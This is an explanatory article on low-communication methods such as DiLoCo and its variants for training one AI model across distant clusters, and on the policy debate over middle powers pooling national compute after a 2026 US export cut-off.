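# Training one AI model across separate national computing clusters

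## Why large models are usually trained in one place

Companies train large AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, on tens of thousands of specialised chips that run as a single machine, usually in one building or on one campus. Some governments also own or fund AI clusters, often called sovereign clusters. Low-communication training methods, the best known of which is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), let distant clusters work on one model while exchanging data only occasionally. Could several states use these methods to pool their clusters into one training run as large as those of the leading companies? If so, how would that affect rules that apply to the computing power of each facility separately? Both answers depend on why the chips normally sit together, which is explained by what happens during a single step of training.

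### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free manual on training with many chips, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and produces predictions. In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the prediction error. Then an optimizer adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the next step starts from the updated model.

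The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it is as big as the model. It describes the slope only at the current parameters, so the chips have to compute a new one each time the parameters change. According to Hugging Face, a batch is usually 4 to 60 million tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which works out to about 230,000 consecutive steps.

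A single chip doesn't have enough memory to train a large model. Even a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 112 gigabytes for its parameters, gradients and optimizer records, while Nvidia's H100, the industry's usual reference chip, has 80. Time is an even bigger obstacle. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates that an iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

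### The units

The computation used to train a model is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A person doing one sum a second on a pocket calculator would perform 86,400 FLOP in a day. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

FLOP per second measures computing speed. The iPad in Epoch AI's comparison performs 38 trillion operations per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* quotes the H100's marketed rating, which works out to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and roughly double that on 8-bit numbers.

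Clusters contain different kinds of chips, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. One AI chip costs about as much as a new car and draws about as much power as a microwave oven running nonstop, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, so two clusters with the same number of them can train a model at very different speeds if one has a poor network. For chips spread over several countries, it is uncertain whether the network would be good enough.

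A cluster's computing speed is easy to confuse with the total computation it performs, and the difference matters for regulation. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of peak 16-bit speed, the utilisation that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes, performs about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips each reach the same total in the same time if they lose no time waiting for one another. A training-compute threshold, which applies once a model's training has used a certain total of FLOP, treats the two cases alike. A per-facility threshold applies to the capacity of a single site, so it may cover the large cluster and miss all ten small ones.

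Two more measures describe the links between chips. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*. At that rate, sending the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 16 bits per entry, takes about half an hour. Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message from Texas to New York takes at least 12.5 milliseconds. Operators can buy more bandwidth by adding fibres, but they cannot reduce latency below the limit set by distance.

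### Splitting the work

The usual way to put many chips on one model is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The shares differ, so the gradients differ too. If every replica followed its own gradient, the result would soon be many models instead of one. The replicas therefore average their gradients before any parameter moves (engineers call this exchange an all-reduce). In the simplest version the update is

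new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where g₁ to g_N are the gradients of the N replicas and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. With equal shares, the average is the gradient of the whole batch. Rounding aside, N replicas take the same step that one enormous chip would have taken, so splitting the work this way costs nothing in model quality. The cost is in communication: an exchange as large as the model, at every one of those 230,000 steps.

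*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what these methods mean for AI governance, gives an example in which chips take 4 seconds to process a batch and 1 second to synchronise, so they waste 20% of their time. Over the public internet, synchronising might take 60 seconds, and the chips would compute for only 4 of every 64 seconds, or 6.25% of the time. Over 230,000 steps, the minute-long pauses alone would add up to more than five months.

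Engineers can hide part of the delay. The backward pass finishes the last layers of the model first, and their gradients can travel while the chips are still computing the rest. This works only as long as the computing takes longer than the sending. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a textbook chapter by engineers who were then at Google DeepMind, derives the condition:

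B / X > C / W

B is the number of tokens in the batch, X the number of chips that share it, C the speed of a chip in FLOP per second and W the bandwidth of each chip in bytes per second. More tokens per chip means more computing, while the gradient stays the same size. Over one set of the fast links inside a cluster of Google's TPU v5p chips, the condition requires about 2,550 tokens per chip. For 10,000 chips that is a batch of 25 million tokens, well within the normal range. If the bandwidth per chip were a hundred times lower, as it easily might be over a long shared cable, the batch would have to grow to 2.5 billion tokens.

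Past a certain point, called the critical batch size, adding tokens to the batch is mostly wasteful because the gradient is already about as accurate as it will get. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, warns that training also becomes unstable past this size. Developers can increase the batch size somewhat, but not nearly enough to make up for an ordinary internet connection.

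Combining gradients at every step also means that the whole run moves only as fast as its slowest part. When Meta trained Llama 3, one slow group of chips could hold back all the others, according to @Scale (2024), a conference for engineers of large systems. A failed machine is worse than a slow one because it stops an ordinary synchronous run entirely. Foreman reports 419 failures in 54 days for the largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 16,000 H100s. That is about one failure every three hours. Software recovered from 99% of them automatically.

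Data parallelism alone is not enough for a model too big for one chip, so developers also split the model itself. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which must swap partial results before the next operation starts. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, and each group passes its output to the next.

Distance slows these methods by very different amounts. Suppose a model has 100 layers and tensor parallelism requires four swaps per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for a total of 400 waits in a row. Between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, with a delay of roughly 10 milliseconds each way, the waits alone take 4 seconds, however much bandwidth there is. Data parallelism incurs the delay only about once per step, and can overlap much of the exchange with computing. Pipeline parallelism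 sends fairly little data, and only to the neighbouring group, so it can also span long distances, although some chips sit idle while they wait for their first input. NVIDIA likewise recommends data and pipeline parallelism between data centres and tensor parallelism within them.

In practice, developers combine the methods, using tensor parallelism within each server and data parallelism across the slowest links. For distant clusters, this naturally means one replica per site. Each site then needs enough memory for the whole model, which is a modest requirement. By Hugging Face's figures, training a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 6,500 gigabytes, the memory of 81 H100s, plus working space for the text being processed.

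Ordinary data parallelism can work over long distances if the link is good. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, and the split run kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. NVIDIA sells this equipment, and one cloud company, Oracle, ran both sites with the same number of chips in each, so the conditions were about as favourable as they get. Still, the result shows that a large synchronous run doesn't have to take place at a single site.

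Epoch AI argues that developers could spread even a ten-gigawatt training run over two dozen sites, but expects them to prefer a single campus for as long as they can find the power for one. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software, and every extra site needs its own permits. A single campus also lets a company adopt future training methods that need much more communication. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that training in one data center would remain the norm for another two years because individual sites were growing fast enough. Developers therefore train in one place partly because of physical constraints and partly because it is convenient, and convenience matters less when none of the participants owns a big enough campus.

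### Three arrangements that go by the same name

Some companies already train one model across several of their own data centers. Google did this with Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told Data Center Dynamics that this protects a run against power trouble at one site and allows a larger cluster than one site has the space and power for. Lockwood writes in notes on multi-cluster training that OpenAI has confirmed training GPT-4.5 this way, and that Microsoft advertises a private network for joining its data centers into one training machine. The companies have not said how far apart the sites in these runs were. Google DeepMind (2026) has since presented a version of DiLoCo for data centers spread around the globe.

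Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on volunteers' chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI lists three difficulties that a single data center does not have: low bandwidth, a changing mix of different machines, and trusting strangers' work. It considers low bandwidth the most serious. It forecasts that such projects, though growing about twentyfold a year, are unlikely to gather as much computing power as a frontier developer this decade.

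The third arrangement is the pooled run, in which several states use their sovereign clusters to train one model. People tend to confuse it with the other two because writers use "decentralized training" loosely. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* and Epoch AI both apply the phrase to companies that spread a run over multiple data centers, while the startups use it for training by volunteers.

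Kryś and colleagues propose a distinction between "distributed" and "decentralised" training. They define distributed training as running across distant sites with a central entity in charge, and decentralised training as relying on computing power from a community, with no central coordinator. They also classify training runs by whether one party or many contribute and whether the chips sit in one location or many. They place GPT-4.5 under one party and many locations, and INTELLECT-1, a model that Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors, under many parties and many locations.

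A pooled run fits this scheme awkwardly because the grid sorts projects by who contributes, while the definitions sort them by who coordinates. If states pooled their clusters, the run would have many owners and one coordinator. On the grid it belongs next to INTELLECT-1, because several parties contribute. By the definitions it is almost certainly distributed training, because governments are unlikely to commit expensive machines to a run that nobody directs. This mismatch doesn't arise when a company joins its own sites, since the company is both contributor and coordinator. In an ideal volunteer network, many parties contribute and nobody coordinates, though Kryś and colleagues point out that no project has fully reached that ideal.

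In engineering terms, a pooled run would be closer to Google's runs than to the volunteer runs, because it would have a handful of large sites, known in advance, whose owners could lease dedicated fibre. The volunteer runs still show how little communication a run can get by with. But while a company can keep its own data centers in a run until the end, a coordinator working for five governments would have only their agreement, and any of them could take its cluster back partway through.

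## How low-communication training works

Exchanging gradients after every step keeps the sites' copies of the model identical. In low-communication training, each site takes many steps alone, so the copies drift apart, and the sites periodically merge them and continue training from the merged model. Merging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of 500, but the merged model no longer exactly matches what one chip large enough to train it alone would have produced.

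### Local SGD and federated averaging

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) traces periodic synchronization back to a 1993 paper. By 2010 researchers were training copies of a model in parallel and averaging their parameters from time to time, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026). The simplest version, local SGD, uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule from the previous section. Every replica applies this rule to its own data for H steps, and then all replicas replace their parameters with the average.

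In 2017 McMahan and colleagues used the same procedure to train a model on data stored on people's mobile devices without collecting the data. Each device trained locally and shared only the resulting change to the model, a method they called federated averaging. Reddi and colleagues generalised it in 2021 by treating the averaged change as if it were a gradient and feeding it to a second optimizer, which determines how far the shared model moves. DiLoCo builds on this two-level scheme.

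Averaging is not guaranteed to produce a good model, because after the first local step the sites have different parameters and compute their later gradients at different points. If two networks are trained separately from different random starting points, averaging them can produce a model that performs far worse than either. When copies start from the same parameters, the models on the straight line between them, including their average, often perform well. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Periodic merging depends on it, so every round begins from a common copy.

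Early evidence at scale was discouraging. Ortiz and colleagues tested local SGD on large image-recognition networks in 2021 and found that with 16 or more replicas, quality suffered even with only 8 steps between averages. In most research at the time, replicas synchronized at least every 20 steps, which is too often for sites with a poor connection.

### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, applied the two-level scheme to language models and stretched the interval to 500 steps. One round goes as follows:

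1. Every site loads the same parameters, θ, and draws on its own share of the training data.
2. Each site takes H inner steps, which are ordinary training steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. An outer optimizer uses the average to update θ, and all sites start the next round from the new θ.

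With M replicas, where θ₁ to θ_M are the parameters the sites have reached, the averaged outer gradient is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

The "gradient" is the model's weights before the H steps minus its weights after them, so subtracting it moves the shared model towards the weights the sites reached. It is not computed directly from data.

The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set that parameter's step size. In DiLoCo, these averages stay at the site that computes them.

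The outer optimizer is Nesterov momentum. It keeps a velocity, v, which remembers earlier outer gradients and fades by a factor β each round. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write the update out in full:

new v = β × old v + Δ

new θ = θ − α × (Δ + β × new v)

Here α is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.9.

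Several familiar methods are special cases of DiLoCo. Without the momentum, it is federated averaging. If H is also 1 and the inner optimizer is plain SGD, each outer gradient is the inner learning rate times an ordinary gradient, and with α = 1 DiLoCo becomes the ordinary data parallelism of the previous section. Merging only once, at the end of training, produces what researchers call a model soup.

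DiLoCo is still a form of data parallelism, so every site holds a full copy of the model. Engineers can split that copy across the chips within a site, and different sites can use different types of chip. But a site can't take part by itself if its chips don't have enough combined memory to hold the whole model.

DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary training, because a site stores the last shared θ and the velocity alongside its working copy. At 32 bits per number, these add about 3,240 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters, on top of the 6,500 gigabytes that ordinary training needs. The inner steps don't use this extra data, so a site can keep it in the cheaper memory of the host computers.

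### One parameter, two sites

Suppose the model has a single parameter, which starts at 1.00 at each of two sites. After H inner steps on different data, it is 0.80 at one site and 0.90 at the other. The sites' outer gradients are 0.20 and 0.10, and the mean is 0.15.

Local SGD would subtract the whole mean, and both sites would continue from 0.85. With an outer learning rate of 0.7 and no momentum, the step would be 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 and the model would land at 0.895. With DiLoCo's momentum it goes further. The velocity was zero before the first round, so it is now 0.15, and

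new θ = 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.15 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 0.80

That is as far as the faster site got by itself.

Now the second round. Both sites start at 0.80 and end at 0.68 and 0.72, so the outer gradients are 0.12 and 0.08, with a mean of 0.10. The velocity becomes 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.235, and

new θ = 0.80 − 0.7 × (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.235) ≈ 0.58

The step is 0.218, more than double the average distance the sites moved. Of this, 0.133 comes from the new outer gradient and 0.085 is left over from the first round, so the model would still have moved by 0.085 if the sites had not moved in round two. If the sites reported a mean of 0.10 every round, the step would grow towards 0.70.

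Researchers do not understand well why overshooting like this helps. Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer because it worked best, and they suggest only that its correction suits outer gradients that span hundreds of steps. Plain SGD and Adam both did poorly in that role, and Adam was unstable. Outer momentum also helped in work by Sarfi and colleagues, where removing it raised the final loss (prediction error, so lower is better) of a 512-million-parameter model from 2.76 to 2.87.

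The toy example has only one parameter, so two sites can move only in the same direction or in opposite ones. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that in real models, the outer gradients of different sites are almost at right angles to each other. The average of eight such vectors is about 35% as long as each one. Most of what a site does in a round therefore cancels out in the average, so steps that look risky in the toy example are less risky in practice.

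### Choosing the interval and the learning rates

A longer interval reduces communication but lets the copies drift further apart. With H = 500, the run in the previous section would have only 460 minute-long pauses, which would add less than eight hours instead of more than five months.

The interval can change during a run. Developers normally lower the inner learning rate as training goes on, so the sites drift more slowly and can go longer without merging. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts H during the run using two measurements: how far the sites moved, and how much of that movement remains after averaging. For two sites, the second measurement ranges from 0, when the moves cancel, to 2, when they are identical. The sites in the toy example score 1.8 in round one. If drift and agreement look normal, the program tries a longer interval.

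A longer interval also changes the effect of momentum, since each outer step covers more training. AutoLoCo corrects for this by making the velocity decay faster. If the interval doubles at a constant learning rate, for example, β falls from 0.9 to 0.9², or 0.81. In tests with a 215-million-parameter model and in further training of an existing 8-billion-parameter one, AutoLoCo needed 27% fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo. This saving is useful but small compared with the 500-fold reduction from DiLoCo itself.

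Tuning matters more when a run is too expensive to repeat. Developers normally find good settings on small models and carry them over to the large one. In *DistP*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is safe with local updates. If the sites simply average, the inner learning rate carries over to wider and deeper models, to longer intervals and, roughly, to a larger number of sites. With outer momentum, the settings still carry over to larger models, but changing the batch size or the interval can mean retuning the inner and outer learning rates together. A pooled run whose membership changes halfway could therefore need retuning, because the number of sites and the total batch size would change. The largest model they tested had 823 million parameters. They also averaged AdamW's records at each merge, which DiLoCo doesn't do and which roughly triples the data sent.

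### Spreading out the exchange

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare but does not make them smaller. At each exchange, every site sends an update as big as the model and then waits. With an exchange every 500 steps, the line between two countries would be idle for 499 steps and overloaded at the 500th, and the chips would be idle during the transfer.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) solves the first problem by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizing them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, one fragment synchronizes at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still goes 100 steps between merges, and the total data sent stays the same, but it is no longer sent all at once. A 24-layer model has eight such fragments, so the peak load falls to an eighth.

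Douillard and colleagues solve the second problem by letting the sites continue training while a fragment is in transit. The averaged result arrives a few steps late, after the site has already updated its own copy of the fragment, so the site blends the two versions, for example in equal parts. Quality hardly suffered with delays of up to ten steps, but they recommend no more than five because longer delays save little extra time.

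The arriving update is stale because the sites computed it from an older version of the model than the one they apply it to. A very slow link might need the whole interval of H steps to deliver an update. Delayed DiLoCo allows for this by applying each averaged outer gradient one full round late, but it trains worse as a result. Eager DiLoCo partly corrects this by having each site replace its own old contribution with its newest one. But then every site applies a slightly different update, and the copies of the model drift apart.

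*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to overlap the whole exchange with training without using stale updates. Every site keeps a main version of the model and a preview of the next version. The site trains for H steps from the main version while the outer gradients from the last preview are in transit. When they arrive, the site uses them to build the next preview, then trains for H steps from that preview while the main version's outer gradients are in transit. It then averages the two sets of outer gradients and applies the result to the main version. Sites can therefore train throughout the exchange, and they all apply the same update.

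In reported tests with models of up to half a billion parameters and up to 16 replicas, LACCO beat the other methods that overlap communication with computation. It needs a second set of parameters and optimizer state, though the reported overhead was small. LACCO does not address slow or failed sites.

### Sending fewer bits

Sites can also shrink each message through quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. Training programs often use 16 or 32 bits per number, while Streaming DiLoCo sends outer gradients with 4. One bit holds the sign and three hold the exponent, so each value becomes plus or minus one of at most eight magnitudes, each twice the one before. The receiving site adds the values at 32-bit precision, so the averaging doesn't make the rounding worse. Sending 4-bit outer gradients every 100 steps, instead of 16-bit gradients at every step, cuts traffic by a factor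 of 100 × 4 = 400. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, Douillard and colleagues put the traffic at 1.1 terabytes, compared with 441 terabytes for ordinary data parallelism.

Such coarse rounding is tolerable because an outer gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, and the errors from different sites and rounds partly cancel. When the Decoupled DiLoCo Team went from 16 bits to 4, the loss rose by 0.09%, but it rose by 32% at 2 bits and by 83% at 1 bit.

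Sparsification drops most entries of the outer gradient. In the top-k version, each site sends only the k largest. Douillard and colleagues found this clearly worse than sending entries at lower precision. Small entries are often small in every round, so a parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction would never get them.

With error feedback, each site keeps the values it didn't send and adds them to the next round's outer gradient, so small changes are delayed rather than lost. Suppose a site may send one number per round, and its outer gradient for three parameters is (0.20, 0.03, 0.01). It sends 0.20 and keeps (0, 0.03, 0.01). If the next outer gradient is (0.02, 0.03, 0.01), adding the kept values gives (0.02, 0.06, 0.02), and the site sends 0.06, which is now the largest entry.

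SparseLoCo, the method of Sarfi and colleagues, combines this with DiLoCo's long intervals. For each site, with a buffer e that starts at zero:

e = β × old e + the site's outer gradient

message = the k largest entries of e, rounded to 2 bits

new e = e − message

The sites average the messages, multiply by the outer learning rate and subtract the result from θ. They use no outer momentum, which was the main discovery. Adding top-k to standard DiLoCo gave poor results. But the buffer and the velocity both keep a decaying record of past outer gradients and are nearly the same, so the buffer can also serve as the velocity. To check this, the researchers gave each site its own velocity and removed its largest entries after every round, as top-k would. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for standard DiLoCo.

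SparseLoCo applies top-k separately to blocks of 4,096 parameters. In one setting, each site sends 128 entries per block, or about 3%. For the 512-million-parameter model, the message was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo at 8 bits, and the loss was slightly lower than DiLoCo's. The 2-bit values take up only about 4 of the 17 megabytes. Nearly all the rest records which entries were sent, so rounding the values more coarsely would save very little.

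Two bits suffice in SparseLoCo but ruin the model in Google's test. The likely reason is error feedback, which means SparseLoCo keeps its rounding errors and corrects them later. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the rounding scheme and the simulated hardware failures in Google's. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

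### Sites that fail or fall behind

In all the methods so far, every site waits for the slowest one. One broken link can also cause a merge that includes all sites to fail. DiLoCo can tolerate some missed merges, since a site that misses one can keep training alone until the next. The 2026 papers present methods designed around this tolerance.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* does not require all copies to be identical at the start of a round. In the version with no waiting, each site applies the outer step using only its own outer gradient and immediately continues training, while the sites average the resulting models in the background. In the toy example, with a learning rate of 1 and no momentum, the sites would continue from 0.80 and 0.90 while the average, 0.85, is computed. If they then move by a further 0.08 and 0.06, each subtracts its own move from 0.85, giving 0.77 and 0.79. The copies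 never match exactly, but the background averaging repeatedly brings them closer together.

Sites can keep their copies of the model more closely matched by also averaging their latest outer gradients in random pairs, called gossip, though this adds some waiting. If one exchange fails, the run continues with the copies slightly less matched. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tested this method on models of up to about a billion parameters. Over slow links, it used the chips much more efficiently than DiLoCo did, with training progress that ranged from comparable to nearly identical.

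Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, keeps a common reference copy but stops waiting for everyone. It calls the sites learners and adds a central synchronizer, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the reference copy and the outer optimizer. Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since its last update. The model is divided into 24 fragments, and the syncer handles one per step:

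1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of Google's tests the quorum was one.
2. If there is time left, it waits a little longer for others. This is the grace window.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, and ignores the rest for now.
4. It merges these versions, giving more weight to learners that have done more work, and takes an outer step with Nesterov momentum.
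5. It sends out the new fragment, which each learner swaps in when it arrives, without pausing.

The grace window doesn't slow training because it uses only spare time. In Google's tests, an exchange could take up to two training steps. If a step takes 10 seconds, that limit is 20 seconds. If gathering the quorum takes 3 seconds and the exchange itself takes 5, 12 seconds remain, and the syncer can spend most of them waiting for slower learners. In a test with two types of chip and deliberately uneven speeds, the machines did useful work only 84% of the time when the syncer waited for all eight learners. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the model got worse because most merges included only one learner. Adding the grace window restored the model's quality while keeping the machines busy 100% of the time.

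A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. If one learner has done 24 steps of a million tokens each, and another, equally large but half as fast, has done 12, their weights are 2 to 1. In the toy example, with the faster learner at 0.80, this would make the mean outer gradient 0.167 instead of 0.15. A learner that lost half its chips and did 24 steps of half a million tokens would count for even less, at 4 to 1 against the first learner, because its smaller batches also make its gradients noisier. In a pooled run, a state with a small cluster could therefore take part without holding up the others, but its data would have less influence on the model.

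Decoupled DiLoCo also changes the averaging: for most of the model, the syncer averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately. Outer gradients are nearly at right angles to each other, so a plain average gets shorter as learners join, and the outer learning rate then needs retuning. If one learner moves by (0.2, 0) and another by (0, 0.2), the plain average is (0.1, 0.1), which is only 0.14 long. The syncer keeps that direction but makes the step 0.2 long, the average of the two lengths.

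Researchers do not yet agree on the best way to merge the sites' updates. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes two alternatives. IsoLoCo evens out the strength of the averaged update across all its directions. MuLoCo keeps the merging step unchanged and replaces AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, which makes the sites' updates more consistent. Google's team tried the merging rule behind IsoLoCo and found it worse than both plain averaging and the team's own method.

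To test the whole system, the team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means one fails every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism did useful work 58% of the time, even with software that can keep running without the broken part. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners did useful work 88% of the time. The real runs used only thousands of chips, all belonging to one company. In a run pooled between states, someone would have to operate the syncer, and the other states would have to trust that operator.

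### Splitting the model across sites

Other methods use pipeline parallelism between sites, so each site holds only some of the model's layers. But for every batch, activations (the layers' outputs) must cross each boundary between sites on the forward pass, and gradients must cross it on the backward pass. These methods have no counterpart to H that would let a site work alone for 500 steps.

In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) designed such a system for cheap, unreliable machines. Several machines serve each block of layers, and the system sends each piece of work to whichever is free, giving more to the faster ones. If a machine drops out, another in its group takes over its work, and machines can move to a block that has become a bottleneck. They also pointed out that splitting gets easier as models grow. For layers of width n, the computing grows with n³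 but the data sent grows only with n², so the chips compute for longer per byte sent. They trained a model whose 1 billion parameters were reused across layers, so that it worked like one with 13 billion, over links slower than 200 megabits per second.

Pipeline traffic is harder to compress than outer gradients. An outer gradient with small errors still gives a usable direction, and later rounds can correct it. Activations feed directly into the next layers, so an error in them carries through all the layers that follow. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) warns that even small distortions can build up from stage to stage and corrupt training.

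Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) at the startup Pluralis Research get around this in *Subspace Networks* by changing the model. They force certain weight matrices to stay within a small set of directions that is shared with every site in advance. Each site subtracts a fixed part of its activations that the receiver can compute itself, and the remainder lies within the same directions. The site can then send a short list of coordinates, and the receiver rebuilds the activations exactly. This cuts the traffic by up to 99%. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its layers spread over four regions, and it learned as well as one trained over data-center links. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that a public training run has since used the technique.

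The two families can be combined. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each block of layers, so a replica can be split across several locations. Two or three states with small clusters could in principle share one replica, while larger states each host their own. The states sharing a replica would need better links to each other than to the rest, because they would exchange data continuously.

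DiLoCo and its descendants are the simpler choice for clusters large enough to hold the whole model. They also give every site a complete copy from the first round, so a state that withdraws halfway can keep a working model. When layers are split across sites, a site that leaves has only a piece of the model, which is useless on its own.

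## Three views on pooling national clusters

Companies developed most of the methods in the previous section for their own use. Policy researchers have since asked whether states should use them too. They mainly mean "middle powers" such as France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which can afford AI clusters but have no developer that matches the leading ones in the United States and China. Some researchers think these states can reach the frontier only by pooling their resources. Others accept that distant clusters can work together but expect a pooled run to fall behind because it would have too few chips. A third view is that money, staff and chips should go into one project, ideally in one place.

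### The cut-off of June 2026

The question became more urgent in June 2026. Anthropic had just given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. The government later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), says the episode still showed how much of the world depends on Washington for access to the best models.

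The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In *The Moonshot*, an essay written within days of the cut-off, Leicht (2026) explains that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. The order wasn't aimed at allies, which makes it harder for them to bargain their way out of it.

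Renting American chips is not a safe alternative either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology, including the use of chips through the cloud.

### Pooling as the way in

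*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made the case for pooling before the cut-off. According to the memo, if a state relies on American or Chinese models, their owners can copy its data, raise prices or withdraw the service, but a state that avoids those models may fall behind economically and militarily. The memo's 29 contributors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, want middle powers to avoid both risks by building a frontier model together.

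Their main argument is economic. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article that presents the memo on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. States can therefore share the cost of training and each run the finished model on their own chips. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025. Five states sharing that run equally would each pay about $1.3 billion. The projection assumes that costs will keep growing 2.4 times a year, as they have in the past, and leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

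One could object that good models are already free. Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models, some of which are only months behind the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the licences can exclude military and other uses, and that governments will press developers to stop releasing models once they become dangerous enough. A state that always follows must also pay repeatedly to catch up, without the income that leaders earn from being first. Brookings is less convinced, because cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. It recommends that middle powers share some major training runs but concentrate on industrial AI in fields such as power grids and hospitals, where buyers care who controls the system.

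The blueprint relies only partly on distributed training. It proposes a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state, because good researchers want to work near each other. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, could run across borders, while individual sites handle fine-tuning and everyday use. Abecassis and colleagues concede that concentrated computing power will keep "marginal performance advantages".

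Their evidence that states can already train together is also thin. They cite a collaboration between GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each country's data stays in that country. According to the article on the OECD's site, the collaboration "will focus on" such techniques, which sounds more like a plan than a result. Neither text mentions a model that the partners have trained.

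*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, makes the technical case more fully, though only for Europe. Negele also worked on the blueprint, so the two documents are not independent. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele consider a lack of capital the main reason Europe trails the United States and China, but their report is about the narrower bottlenecks of power, compute and politics.

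They expect pooling to help most with getting power. Utilities would rather supply several smaller sites than one that needs several gigawatts, and developers can apply for grid connections in several countries at once instead of waiting in one queue. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI, and utilities worry that a single giant customer could go bankrupt and leave them with power lines nobody needs.

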